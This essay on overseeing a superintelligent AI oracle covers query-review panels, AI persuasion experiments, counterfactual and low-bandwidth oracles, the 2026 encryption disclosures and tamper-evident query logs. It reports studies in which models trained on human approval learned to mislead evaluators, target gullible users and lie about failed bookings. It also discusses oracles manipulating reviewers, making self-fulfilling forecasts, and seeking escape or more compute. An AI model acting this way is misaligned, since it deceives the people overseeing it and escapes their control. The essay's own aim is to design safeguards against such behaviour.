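Unlike peer reviewers, who can read the finished paper, a panel that approves queries must judge a question without seeing the answer, and most of the danger lies in the answer. In 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were studying which elements form when neutrons strike uranium. A review panel would have had little reason to stop them. It turned out that the uranium nucleus splits, and the first atomic bomb exploded less than seven years later. An alarming question can also have a harmless answer, for example when it asks for a method that doesn't exist.

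With a superintelligent oracle, this difficulty would be greatest for the most valuable questions, because a reviewer who could foresee the answer would have little need to ask. Reviewers can still recognise some dangers from the subject alone, such as a request for a deadlier virus. For other dangers, they may do no better than the NeurIPS committees, each of which may have caught only 13 percent of the papers that deserved a flag. At that rate, three reviewers would let about two-thirds of dangerous queries through, even if each had a veto.

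Extra reviewers help only if they notice different dangers. Suppose every competent reviewer recognises the same 80 percent of dangerous queries. Each catches as many as in the earlier example, but three reviewers with vetoes would let through 20 percent of dangerous queries instead of 0.8 percent, and a hundred would do no better. This can happen even if the reviewers have different briefings and employers, because the queries they miss look harmless to all of them.

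The panel would also have trouble learning from experience. If it blocks a query, nobody sees the answer, so it never finds out whether the query was safe. If it passes a dangerous one, it learns of the mistake only when someone does harm and investigators trace the harm back to the answer. The body could put a random sample of blocked queries to the oracle under strict isolation and have one specialist read the answers. This would show how often the panel blocks safe queries, but it would also produce some of the answers that the panel was trying to prevent.

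Reviewing each answer again before release would catch some dangers that the first vote missed, but the reviewers would have read the hazardous answers.

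## Whether the oracle can influence the people who vet its questions

An honest panel might also make mistakes in a pattern that favors the oracle, because the panel's members learn about the world partly from the oracle's answers and then decide what people may ask it next.

Persuasion is the most obvious way for an answer to affect a later approval. A reviewer who reads the oracle's answer about one virus might become convinced that a query about a more dangerous one is safe, even if everything in the answer is true. Suppose 20 facts bear on the safety of the second query, 12 of them worrying, and the answer has room for five. If the oracle picks five reassuring ones, a checker who verifies each fact will find nothing wrong. David Rand, who studies AI persuasion, told AIhub that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission".

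A body can also come to depend on its oracle. If a health ministry has planned around the oracle's epidemic forecasts for five years, a reviewer who wants to suspend it will be held responsible for the next outbreak that nobody predicted. The panel would then accept worse proposals, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model. An oracle could also set members against one another by stressing a query's benefits when talking to one and its risks when talking to another, until each thinks the other unreasonable. Giving every member the same text would make that harder.

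A forecast can influence people without offering any argument. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, give the example of a respected system that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors lose confidence and the company fails, so the forecast comes true. If people read its answers, a system rewarded for accuracy can gain by making its forecasts come true. A forecast that the panel will approve virus queries next year could have a similar effect, because members who think approval is inevitable may stop objecting. A review body should probably never ask its oracle about the body's own decisions.

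### Influence that nobody intended

An oracle might try to influence its reviewers because they could block some further goal it has, such as getting more computing power. But it could also influence them without any such goal, if its training had rewarded answers that people liked. There is much better evidence for this second kind of influence, which reviewers would miss if they looked only for a hidden plan.

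In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that trains a model to give answers people are likely to rate highly. They recruited 35 people to judge answers about long passages, with three minutes per answer, and ten students to judge computer programs, with ten minutes per program. Training made the models more convincing but barely more accurate. In one version of the reading task, evaluators accepted 41 percent of wrong answers before the training and 65 percent after it. The share of incorrect programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points.

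Without being asked to mislead anyone, the models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tend to run. A detection method that worked almost perfectly on a deliberately sabotaged model did no better than chance on these models. The models were small and the evaluators had little time, so the figures may not apply to a panel that has a week. But a developer that trained its oracle on reviewers' ratings would reward the same behavior.

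Training can also teach a model to treat some people differently from others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on approval from users simulated by other language models. In one setting the chatbot acted as a therapist, and gullible users approved when it encouraged them to do something harmful. Even when only 2 percent of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to encourage them and still gave everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for toxicity and flattering agreement did not detect the change.

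The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly. Adding safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up three-quarters of it. In another setting, the chatbot had learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. When a second model filtered out the bad conversations, the chatbot stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

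The experiment had no real users, and the researchers built in the weakness that the chatbot exploited. It still suggests that an average could mislead an auditor, because an oracle might treat nine reviewers properly but not the tenth, who is easiest to please. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target than users, because the model usually knows nothing about them. A review body could get the same protection by never telling the oracle who will read its answers.

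### Experiments on AI persuasion

Most experiments on AI persuasion concern politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 issues in three experiments with 76,977 participants. Extra training raised persuasiveness by up to 51 percent and better instructions by up to 27 percent. Tailoring messages to the individual or using a larger model mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, so fact-checking might catch some attempts at persuasion, but not an answer that misleads only by omission.

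AI now persuades people better than skilled humans do, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The debaters shifted ratings by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral subject, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

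The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It normally made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and messages of about 55 words, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Readers could hardly tell which claims were accurate. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. A panel could therefore wait between reading an answer and voting on a related query, but the study doesn't show whether a week would be long enough.

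Results vary between models and subjects. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that chatbots raised support for an immigration policy by about 20 percentage points, compared with about 14 for a campaign video. An earlier study with an older model had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. Telling the models to rely on information made some of them more persuasive but roughly halved GPT-5's effect.

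*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, compared conversations with Gemini 3 Pro to one-sided information cards. The model was generally more effective than the cards on public policy and investment. Its effects were weakest in health. When it promoted a food supplement, it had no significant effect on what people agreed to do or pay for, and one version of it was less likely than the cards to strengthen their existing preference.

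Akbulut and colleagues also counted manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in the policy conversations. These appeared in 30 percent of replies when the researchers told the model to use them and in 9 percent when they gave it only a hidden goal, yet the model changed people's minds about equally often in both cases. Counting such techniques in an oracle's answers would therefore be a poor way to measure its influence.

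Asking reviewers whether an answer had changed their minds might not reveal the oracle's influence either. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI made people 12.8 points more likely to sign a petition in one study and 19.7 points in another. The effects on attitudes and on actions were uncorrelated, so an answer might change a reviewer's vote, which is an action, without changing the reviewer's stated opinion.

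### From voters to trained reviewers

Reviewers have advantages that these participants lacked, such as specialist knowledge, several days to think and colleagues to consult. They would also know that the oracle might try to influence them, but this knowledge may not protect them much. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment in which short conversations moved voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less. According to Nature Asia (2025), those voters knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

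Medicine provides better evidence about professionals. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent correctly when it was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced radiologists lost almost half their accuracy, although the suggestions gave only a category and no argument for it.

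This was a simulation with an unusually high error rate, so doctors in a clinic might have behaved differently. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a similar result from a study of 223 healthcare professionals, in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were without any. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is hard to verify, and that explanations sometimes increase their trust in wrong advice. A superintelligent oracle's most valuable answers would be very hard to verify and would probably come with excellent explanations.

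People can learn to distrust a bad adviser if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. Those who saw the correct answer after each conversation followed reliable assistants 67 percent of the time and unreliable ones 21 percent. Without this feedback, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 48 percent of the time, and one that was always right only 38 percent. Participants who enjoyed effortful thinking resisted best, which might help in choosing reviewers.

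A review body would get this kind of feedback on forecasts and proofs, but rarely on its own approvals. It could easily come to trust the oracle on questions people can check, then extend that trust to dangerous questions on which nobody has tested it. Armstrong's random checks would measure accuracy on the checkable questions, but might also make members less watchful on the dangerous ones.

Asking for arguments on both sides may help a little. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who saw a language model's preferred answer and could question the model were right 69 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the model alone. People who also read arguments for each of the two possible answers were right 73 percent of the time. This was still no better than the model, but they did better than the first group on the questions the model got wrong, which are the ones a body needs human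 reviewers for.

All of these experiments tested one person at a time, so they provide no evidence on whether a committee resists influence better than its members would alone, or whether an oracle could divide it. They also used AI far weaker than a superintelligence. The medical results are a better guide than the political ones to how a panel of experts would respond, and they suggest that training reduces the problem without removing it.

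### Narrow questions, short answers and separate readers

A narrow question leaves the oracle less choice about what to mention. If reviewers ask for the chance that a trial succeeds, the oracle can't choose which of 20 facts to report. This is one reason to favour predictions over requests for plans, as the 2012 rules do. But a body that asked only narrow questions would miss anything it had not thought to ask about.

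Limiting the oracle to short answers is a stricter version of the same idea. A thousand yes-or-no replies carry at most 1,000 bits, which is 125 characters of ordinary computer text, about one sentence. An oracle limited to such replies can't overwhelm a reviewer with claims, as the models did to people in the persuasion experiments. But the number of bits in an answer is a poor measure of its effect. A "yes" to the question of whether a neighbouring country is about to attack could start a war, and the radiologists made mistakes after seeing a single category.

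*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose from a list of answers its operators consider safe. Suppose the operators trust any message of up to five bits, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits of the answer and another for the last five. Each half would be on the safe list, but nobody would have checked the 1,024 combinations, and the two oracles might both gain by producing a dangerous one.

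The solution is to finish with one answer before asking for the next. The operators split a question in two, check the first answer, reward the oracle for it, shut the oracle down to clear its memory, and only then ask the second part. The oracle must also care only about the reward for its current answer, or it might give a series of harmless replies that add up to something harmful. The method works when people can split a question into parts and check each one separately. It doesn't work for a forecast that nobody can score for two years, unless the body waits that long before asking anything else. Even after a shutdown, the reviewers remember the earlier answers, and their trust in the oracle carries over.

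The body could deal with that by keeping the people who approve questions apart from those who read the answers, so that no answer could persuade an approver directly. Some influence would still get through, because readers would submit follow-up questions and explain why they mattered. The approvers would also know less, and might approve the fifth question in a series without learning that the fourth answer had alarmed everyone who read it. A reasonable compromise would be for readers to tell approvers only whether each answer was hazardous, using a fixed form that leaves no room for the oracle's reasoning.

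### The counterfactual oracle

These measures make it harder for an oracle to influence people. Armstrong's counterfactual oracle is meant to take away its reason to try. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a procedure that, with an erasure rate of 1 in 100 chosen for illustration, would go as follows:

1. The reviewers approve a question about something that a machine can measure later, such as a company's profit next year.
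2. The oracle gives its answer, which nobody sees yet.
3. A random process decides whether to erase the answer. The chance is 1 in 100, and the oracle cannot tell in advance what the result will be.
4. If the process erases the answer, no person ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the true figure, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
5. If the process keeps the answer, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read what it wrote.

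In 99 runs out of 100, people read the oracle's answer and the oracle gets no reward, whatever happens next. It can earn a reward only in the remaining run, when nobody sees its answer and the answer therefore can't change the world. As Everitt and colleagues put it, the oracle lacks the ability to influence the world whenever it has an incentive to do so. It therefore gains nothing from making a self-fulfilling forecast or from winning over a reviewer who will vote on the next query.

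The scoring rule has to reward honest forecasts. If F is the true figure and o is the oracle's answer, one suitable score is −(F − o)². Suppose F is a profit that is equally likely to be 4 or 8. An answer of 6 misses by 2 either way, for an average score of −4. An answer of 8 is exactly right half the time and misses by 4 the other half, for an average of −8. The best answer is always the expected value of F. Since the oracle is scored only when nobody reads its answer, it gives the value expected if nobody reads it.

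Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on the unread forecasts but not on the ones people read.

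An ordinary oracle, scored on the forecasts that people read, would do better to answer 10.5, because the profit would then be 4.2 plus 6.3, exactly as forecast. Its answer would also have raised the company's profit by three-quarters. The counterfactual oracle's answer of 6 is a less accurate guide to what will happen after publication, but it excludes the oracle's own influence. The experiment illustrates the arithmetic and does not test safety, since the network was too simple to scheme.

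The method suits questions about quantities that a machine can measure reliably, preferably soon. The heart-drug trial fits because the panel wants to know how it would end if nobody saw the forecast, although the scoring system would have to wait two years for the result. If nobody had planned a trial, the panel would have to commit to running one whenever the process erased the answer, or the oracle would have no reason to forecast well. The method also suits warnings. The oracle could estimate how many people an epidemic will kill if nobody reads the estimate, but not how many will die once a city has read it and closed its schools. The method works poorly for open requests, such as how to cure a disease, unless a machine can score the reply.

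If each answer has an independent 1 percent chance of being erased, the body has a 63 percent chance of losing at least one of the answers to 100 urgent questions. The body also must not put a lost question to a second oracle. The first oracle might predict this and forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer, which would bring back the self-fulfilling forecasts. In an emergency, reviewers would be under great pressure to break that rule.

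The guarantee also assumes that the oracle tries to maximise only its reward for the current answer, and that it can't interfere with the scoring system. The first is a strong assumption, because Wen's and Williams's teams both trained models for approval and got behaviour that ordinary checks missed. Even an oracle that isn't trying to influence anyone can do so by accident, since a reviewer might trust a sincere forecast too much or read more into it than it contains.

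### Whether any panel could hold out

Yudkowsky has long argued that people should not expect to resist a mind far more intelligent than their own, even if it can only send them text. On this view, how a review body chooses or trains its members hardly matters. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* summarises his related argument that any oracle would behave like an agent with goals. To answer correctly, an oracle has to pick the few correct beliefs out of many possible ones. More computing power would help it do this, so it might try to get more, regardless of the harm to people.

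The last step is doubtful, because a chess program also picks a few good moves out of many and doesn't try to acquire more computers. But nobody can be sure that a superintelligent oracle would be like a chess program, and a body that relied on this could lose everything. The same page describes a stricter position from Luke Muehlhauser's classification of oracles. It holds that an oracle with goals of its own could have a deep impact even through a narrow channel, so it would be safe only if its goals were fully compatible with human ones. Anyone able to build such an oracle could build a safe AI of any kind and would not need an oracle.

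People have tested this in role-plays where one person plays an AI and tries to persuade another, playing its supervisor, to let it out. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention in a footnote that the AI player won surprisingly often. These were informal games, so they show at most that some people give in to others. They are little evidence of how a committee with fixed rules would respond, or of what a superintelligence could do.

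The best reply to Yudkowsky is to restrict the oracle's answers or rewards instead of relying on strong-willed reviewers. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it wants to escape and that at least one possible message would persuade people to release it. Their low-bandwidth oracle is safe only if the list of permitted answers excludes any such message, and their counterfactual oracle is safe only if sending one earns it no reward. Either condition could fail, but engineers can examine a list of answers or a scoring system in advance, whereas they can't check in advance whether a reviewer would resist an argument that nobody has heard yet.

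Checkable answers help for a similar reason. If a computer verifies a proof, the oracle's persuasiveness does not matter. But the decision to approve the next query has no such check, so it is the one that most needs protection from anything the oracle has written.

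## Public records of questions and secrecy of dangerous answers

A reviewer who has been misled by the oracle's arguments, one who wants a job with the developer and one who has bought shares may all vote to approve the same query. To tell them apart, outsiders need the query log and the names of those who read each answer first. Publishing everything would expose a lot of self-dealing but also give every reader the hazardous answers.

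Leaving answers out of the public record helps only partly, because some questions are dangerous too. Suppose the record shows that the body approved a question about one odd property of a common cipher and then withheld the answer. A code-breaker with a hundred possible lines of attack now knows which to try first. But if the body may hide any question it considers dangerous, a corrupt member can hide a profitable question just by calling it dangerous.

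OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government faced a real case of this in 2026.

### Weaknesses in widely used encryption

Encryption usually relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. For example, a computer can multiply two huge prime numbers instantly, but nobody has found a practical way to recover the primes from the product. Large quantum computers could solve some of these problems, so the US standards institute, NIST, has issued "post-quantum" standards that use different mathematics.

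On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates. They said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public.

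The government had spoken first, on 2 December, when the NSA and two other federal cyber offices confirmed that AI companies had disclosed such discoveries. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the agencies did not identify the affected systems but called for faster upgrades.

Private talks had begun months earlier. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that since the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian testing unit, about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because officials feared China might steal the work.

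It is unclear whether they all did. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, relaying a Financial Times report, describes a narrower request under which only tightly defined teams working closely with the NSA would continue. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) inferred that testing was continuing because the companies argued in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The three accounts could all be true if the pause applied to everyone outside the small teams.

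### Who knew, and what outsiders can check

News of the discovery spread unevenly. By 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre knew enough to call it new and valid. Cybernews' *No longer a drill* reports that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said technology companies had been "briefed on something" but that he could not give details. He moved Cloudflare's deadline for replacing its encryption from 2029 to 2027. Members of Congress may have known less than Prince. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that on 30 November two House Democrats were still asking for a classified briefing on whether AI could break encryption.

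The insiders were about ten weeks ahead of the public if the talks began at the very end of summer, and more than five months ahead if they began in June. Both figures count from the first talks, and the discoveries may have come later. Meanwhile, a bank could have signed a long contract for equipment that it would soon have to replace, and anyone who knew the secret could have traded on it.

Outsiders can confirm very little of the official account. Whitehouse's remarks support the claim that a real discovery exists. Nobody can check whether the companies reported it promptly, because they have withheld the dates. The agencies and the companies jointly judged that there is no immediate and widespread threat, so that judgement is not an independent opinion on either of them.

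The NSA also had mixed motives. It protects American systems and breaks foreign codes, and a weakness that few others know about helps it break those codes while the weakness stays secret. VandeHei reports that the agency issued its public warning sooner than even the companies expected, which is some evidence against hoarding. He considers the handling smart and proactive. That may be right, but outsiders can't see what alternatives officials considered or how long they thought of waiting.

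Public sources that might have helped were already unavailable. In June the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The August framework for reviewing models is also secret. VandeHei says the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

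The warnings still gave away a little of the secret, because it is hard to tell people what to replace without also telling attackers where to look. When someone asked Prince which systems were at risk, he said to assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, two common cryptographic methods. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that the agency might want people to abandon certain 256-bit elliptic curves sooner, according to Root.cz's *Cloudflare varuje před RSA a eliptickými křivkami, důkazy o prolomení ale chybí*. Nobody has confirmed his reading.

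### A more open release in the same week

Anthropic handled a less dangerous result more openly. Its unreleased models had found a new quantum attack on lattice problems, the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. At the key sizes people use, the attack is much slower than existing ones, which are already impractical. Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption* reports that the company showed the findings to several cryptographers on 16 November and published them on 30 November. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, 21 cryptographers who advise on how to disclose such discoveries, published its own assessment the same day, so anyone could compare the two.

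Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When* (2026) describes how, in the two weeks in between, a speculative article in Nature and a cryptic post about the new review group fed rumours of a devastating break. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had an advance draft, ended up reassuring cryptocurrency holders himself. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes him asking afterwards why Anthropic had left this to "random folks like me". Knodel would have preferred everyone to wait patiently, but that is a lot to ask of people whose savings might be at stake. A one-line notice that the result did not threaten deployed systems would have revealed almost nothing to an attacker.

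Chris Peikert, a member of the review group, had argued before the release that labs should give academic cryptographers access to their strongest models and publish failed attacks as well as successful ones. In Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*, he warns that uncertainty could push people to abandon sound schemes. His proposal would suit an oracle's log, because defenders can learn what to trust from a list of failed attacks. Attackers could also use the list to avoid wasted effort, though this seems a minor drawback.

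Secrecy also leaves fewer people to check an answer. Earlier in the year, Claude took about a week to improve an attack on a weakened version of a standard cipher, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident that the attack worked. If an answer were hazardous, a few cleared specialists would have to do all the checking.

### The bird flu papers

In December 2011, a US advisory board recommended that journals publish the general conclusions of two dangerous bird flu studies but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US government had asked the board, a panel of outside experts called the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, whether the papers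 should be published.

This compromise was hard to carry out. Scientists who monitor flu wanted to know the mutations so that they could recognise a dangerous strain, but nobody had a system for sending the details only to them. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication after a delay. The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised papers and new information. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both appeared in full by the end of June.

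The board had reasonable grounds for the reversal. Fouchier had clarified, for example, that ferrets did not die when they caught his virus through the air. But Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained in a letter to the National Institutes of Health that officials had designed the agenda and speaker list to produce that outcome. He thought the board had heard a one-sided account of the risks and benefits. The public learned of his complaint because the letter leaked.

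His charge is one person's account, and a member who disliked the result had a reason to blame the agenda. Still, even though the mutations were hazardous, a review body could safely publish the list of speakers, the name of the official who chose them and the names of those who asked to speak and got no slot. Whoever drafts the agenda has considerable power, as Romer and Rosenthal's model shows, and the record of how they used it can usually be public from the first day.

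### Deciding whether to report a software flaw

Intelligence agencies and police who discover a software flaw can tell the maker, who will repair it, or keep it secret and use it to break into computers. The United States has had a procedure for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, since 2010. Outsiders first saw the rules in 2015, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained a heavily redacted copy through a lawsuit. The White House published a fuller charter in 2017.

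Under the charter, an agency reports a new flaw to a secretariat, and other agencies have five working days to say whether they have an interest in it. Representatives of about ten departments and agencies then try to agree on whether to disclose it. If they cannot, they vote, and the losing side can appeal. If they decide to disclose the flaw, they aim to tell its maker within seven working days, and if they keep it secret, they must reconsider that decision every year.

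The yearly review is good because secrecy lapses unless somebody renews it. The weak point is that the NSA, a major user of undisclosed flaws, provides the secretariat and takes charge of any flaw in a cryptographic function the NSA has approved. Nobody has said publicly whether the 2026 discoveries went through this process.

Outsiders mostly see totals, but not the ones they need to judge the process. The government reported that it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which it had also considered in earlier years, but it did not report how many it kept. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the process strongly favours defence, as it would if the government had kept two flaws but not if it had kept 400.

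A software flaw that is kept secret can also leak. The NSA reportedly used one flaw in Windows for more than five years and told Microsoft only after somebody stole the tool that exploited it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. Two months later, hackers used the flaw in the WannaCry attack, which hit more than 200,000 computers, many of them in British hospitals. Any review body that stores dangerous answers would have to plan for the same kind of theft.

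Weaknesses in encryption should stay secret longer than most software flaws. Microsoft could repair Windows in weeks, but MeriTalk reports that federal agencies have until 2035 to replace the encryption in some of their systems. Publication could do harm even after that, because adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, as the NSA warned in WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. New encryption cannot protect a message recorded in 2026. A fixed date for opening every answer would therefore be a mistake.

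### A log that nobody can rewrite

Cryptographic commitments offer a way between full publication and plain secrecy, because the body can fix each record now and open it later or only to auditors. The usual tool is a hash function H, which turns a text of any length into a string of, say, 256 bits. If m is the record and r is a long random number, the body publishes

c = H(r, m)

and keeps r and m secret. To open the record, it reveals both, and anyone can recompute c and see that it matches.

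The random number r prevents guessing. If the body published only the hash of a forecast such as "4 percent", a trader could hash every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which of the 101 codes matched. An unknown r makes that search infeasible. To cheat, the body would need to find two different records with the same code. The best general method takes about 2^128 attempts, or roughly ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second.

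For an oracle, the procedure could go as follows:

1. A company submits its query about the heart drug. The log receives separate codes for the text, the submitter's name and the date, so that the body can later open one without the others.
2. The panel decides, and the log receives codes for the decision, the reasons and the staff briefing.
3. The oracle accepts the query only if it finds the matching entry in the log. The log receives a code for the answer before any person reads it.
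4. Each person who opens the answer adds an entry with their name and the time.
5. Every entry includes the code of the one before it. The body publishes the latest code at the same hour each day, even if nothing has happened, so that the timing gives nothing away.
6. Auditors choose entries at random, after the body has published the day's code, and read them in secret.
7. When the set delay ends, the body opens the entry to everyone, or the auditors publicly extend the delay.

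The fifth step makes the log append-only. Changing entry 40 would change its code and the code of every later entry, so anyone who had saved one of those codes would notice. The body might still show one log to the auditors and another to journalists, so the two groups have to compare their codes.

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Jonathan Frankle, Sunoo Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar system for American courts. Judges issue surveillance orders in secret, and companies that receive them are often forbidden to tell the customer. Under the proposal, judges, investigators and companies each publish cryptographic commitments to what they have done. They add zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about a hidden text is true without revealing the text. An investigator could prove, for instance, that a demand for data stayed within what the judge had allowed.

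The courts could also publish totals without pooling their files. Suppose three courts have issued 12, 7 and 20 orders. Each splits its number into three random pieces that add up to it, keeps one and gives one to each of the others. Each court then announces the sum of the pieces it holds. The three sums add up to 39, but no court has learned another's number. Frankle and colleagues built a prototype and found that it ran fast enough for the whole federal judiciary. Their tests measured speed, not whether judges and police would use the system honestly.

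Eleven mathematicians used a simpler method in February 2026 for the First Proof project. They chose ten research problems that they had recently solved but not published. According to the Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule*, they encrypted their solutions and stored them in a secure depository, published the problems on 5 February and promised to release the solutions on 13 February. AI companies could try the problems without seeing the answers, and the organisers had committed to their proofs in advance.

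Encryption suited proofs that would be public in eight days, but it is a poor choice for hazardous answers. An encrypted file contains the whole text, so anyone who saves it can read it if the cipher ever fails. A 256-bit code, by contrast, is too short to contain a long answer. If r is long enough, almost any text would match the code for some value of r, so even unlimited computing power could not show which text the body had used. Since AI has just found weaknesses in widely used encryption, a review body should publish only the codes and keep the files offline.

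If an oracle found a flaw in the hash function that produces the codes, the oracle's owner might be able to swap one record for another. It is mildly reassuring that OpenAI and Anthropic said their findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, one of which relies on hash functions. To guard against such a flaw, a body could use two unrelated hash functions and leave sealed paper copies with different auditors.

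If both companies in the December case had published daily codes since June, they could now reveal the entries that show when they found the weaknesses and when they told the government, while keeping the methods secret. The public could then judge whether the companies had reported the weaknesses "promptly".

### What the log cannot prove

The log's most serious gap is still unlogged queries, such as those from a thief with a copy of the model. Making the oracle refuse unlogged queries works only if the owner cannot switch off that check or run a second copy without it.

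Auditors could compare the log with the machine's use of computing power, but even a small discrepancy could hide many queries. Suppose the meter shows 10,000 hours of use and logged queries account for 97 percent of them. OpenAI said its October mathematics results took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro each. If the meter counts in the same units, the missing 300 hours could have produced a hundred such results. Auditors would need to account for nearly every hour and know where every copy of the model is.

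A code also does not show that a record is true or complete. A submitter can give a false reason, and a member can photograph an answer on a colleague's screen without adding an entry. The code shows that the text existed by the time the code appeared, but not when somebody first knew the information in it.

Sampling can miss rare abuses. If five of 1,000 entries involve self-dealing and auditors read 100 at random, they have a 41 percent chance of finding at least one of the five. Reading 500 raises the chance to 97 percent, but the auditors then know half of the oracle's answers. They could trade on that foreknowledge, so someone has to monitor them too. Self-dealing is also difficult to recognise when a query has a plausible public purpose.

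### How publicity changes a committee

A log could include the panel's discussions as well as its decisions. The best evidence on the effects comes from the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates. Staff had long taped its meetings to help them write the minutes, and most members believed nobody kept the recordings. In 1993, under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve revealed that transcripts existed and agreed to publish them after five years. Researchers can therefore compare what members said before they knew the public would read their words with what they said afterward.

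In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Ellen Meade and David Stasavage recorded whether members voiced disagreement with the interest rate proposed by the Federal Reserve chairman, Alan Greenspan. Members became less willing to disagree aloud after 1993. Formal votes would have missed much of the disagreement, because members often objected in discussion and then voted with the chairman. Meade's earlier work on 1989 to 1997 had found disagreement in about 30 percent of members' spoken positions but in only 7.5 percent of votes.

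The change could have another cause, since Greenspan's reputation grew during the 1990s and members may have trusted him more. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat tried to address this kind of problem by comparing how newer members and veterans changed. They reasoned that publication should affect newer members more, because they have more to prove, whereas a general shift in the committee should affect both groups. To make the comparison, they used software to sort the words of the transcripts into topics.

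Newer members prepared better once they expected publication, covering more topics and citing more figures when discussing the economy. But they also took less part in the debate over what to do. To weigh the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how much other members later took up the topics each member had raised. By this measure newer members became more influential, which suggests that the better preparation mattered more than the reduced debate.

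This is encouraging for delayed publication, though influencing colleagues does not necessarily lead to good decisions. The loss of debate might also harm a review body more than it harmed the Federal Reserve. Groups already tend to leave out facts that only one member knows, and a toxicologist with a vague worry about an inhaled medicine might keep quiet if the transcript could make her look foolish. Members might also settle matters in private beforehand, which would make the transcript useless as a record.

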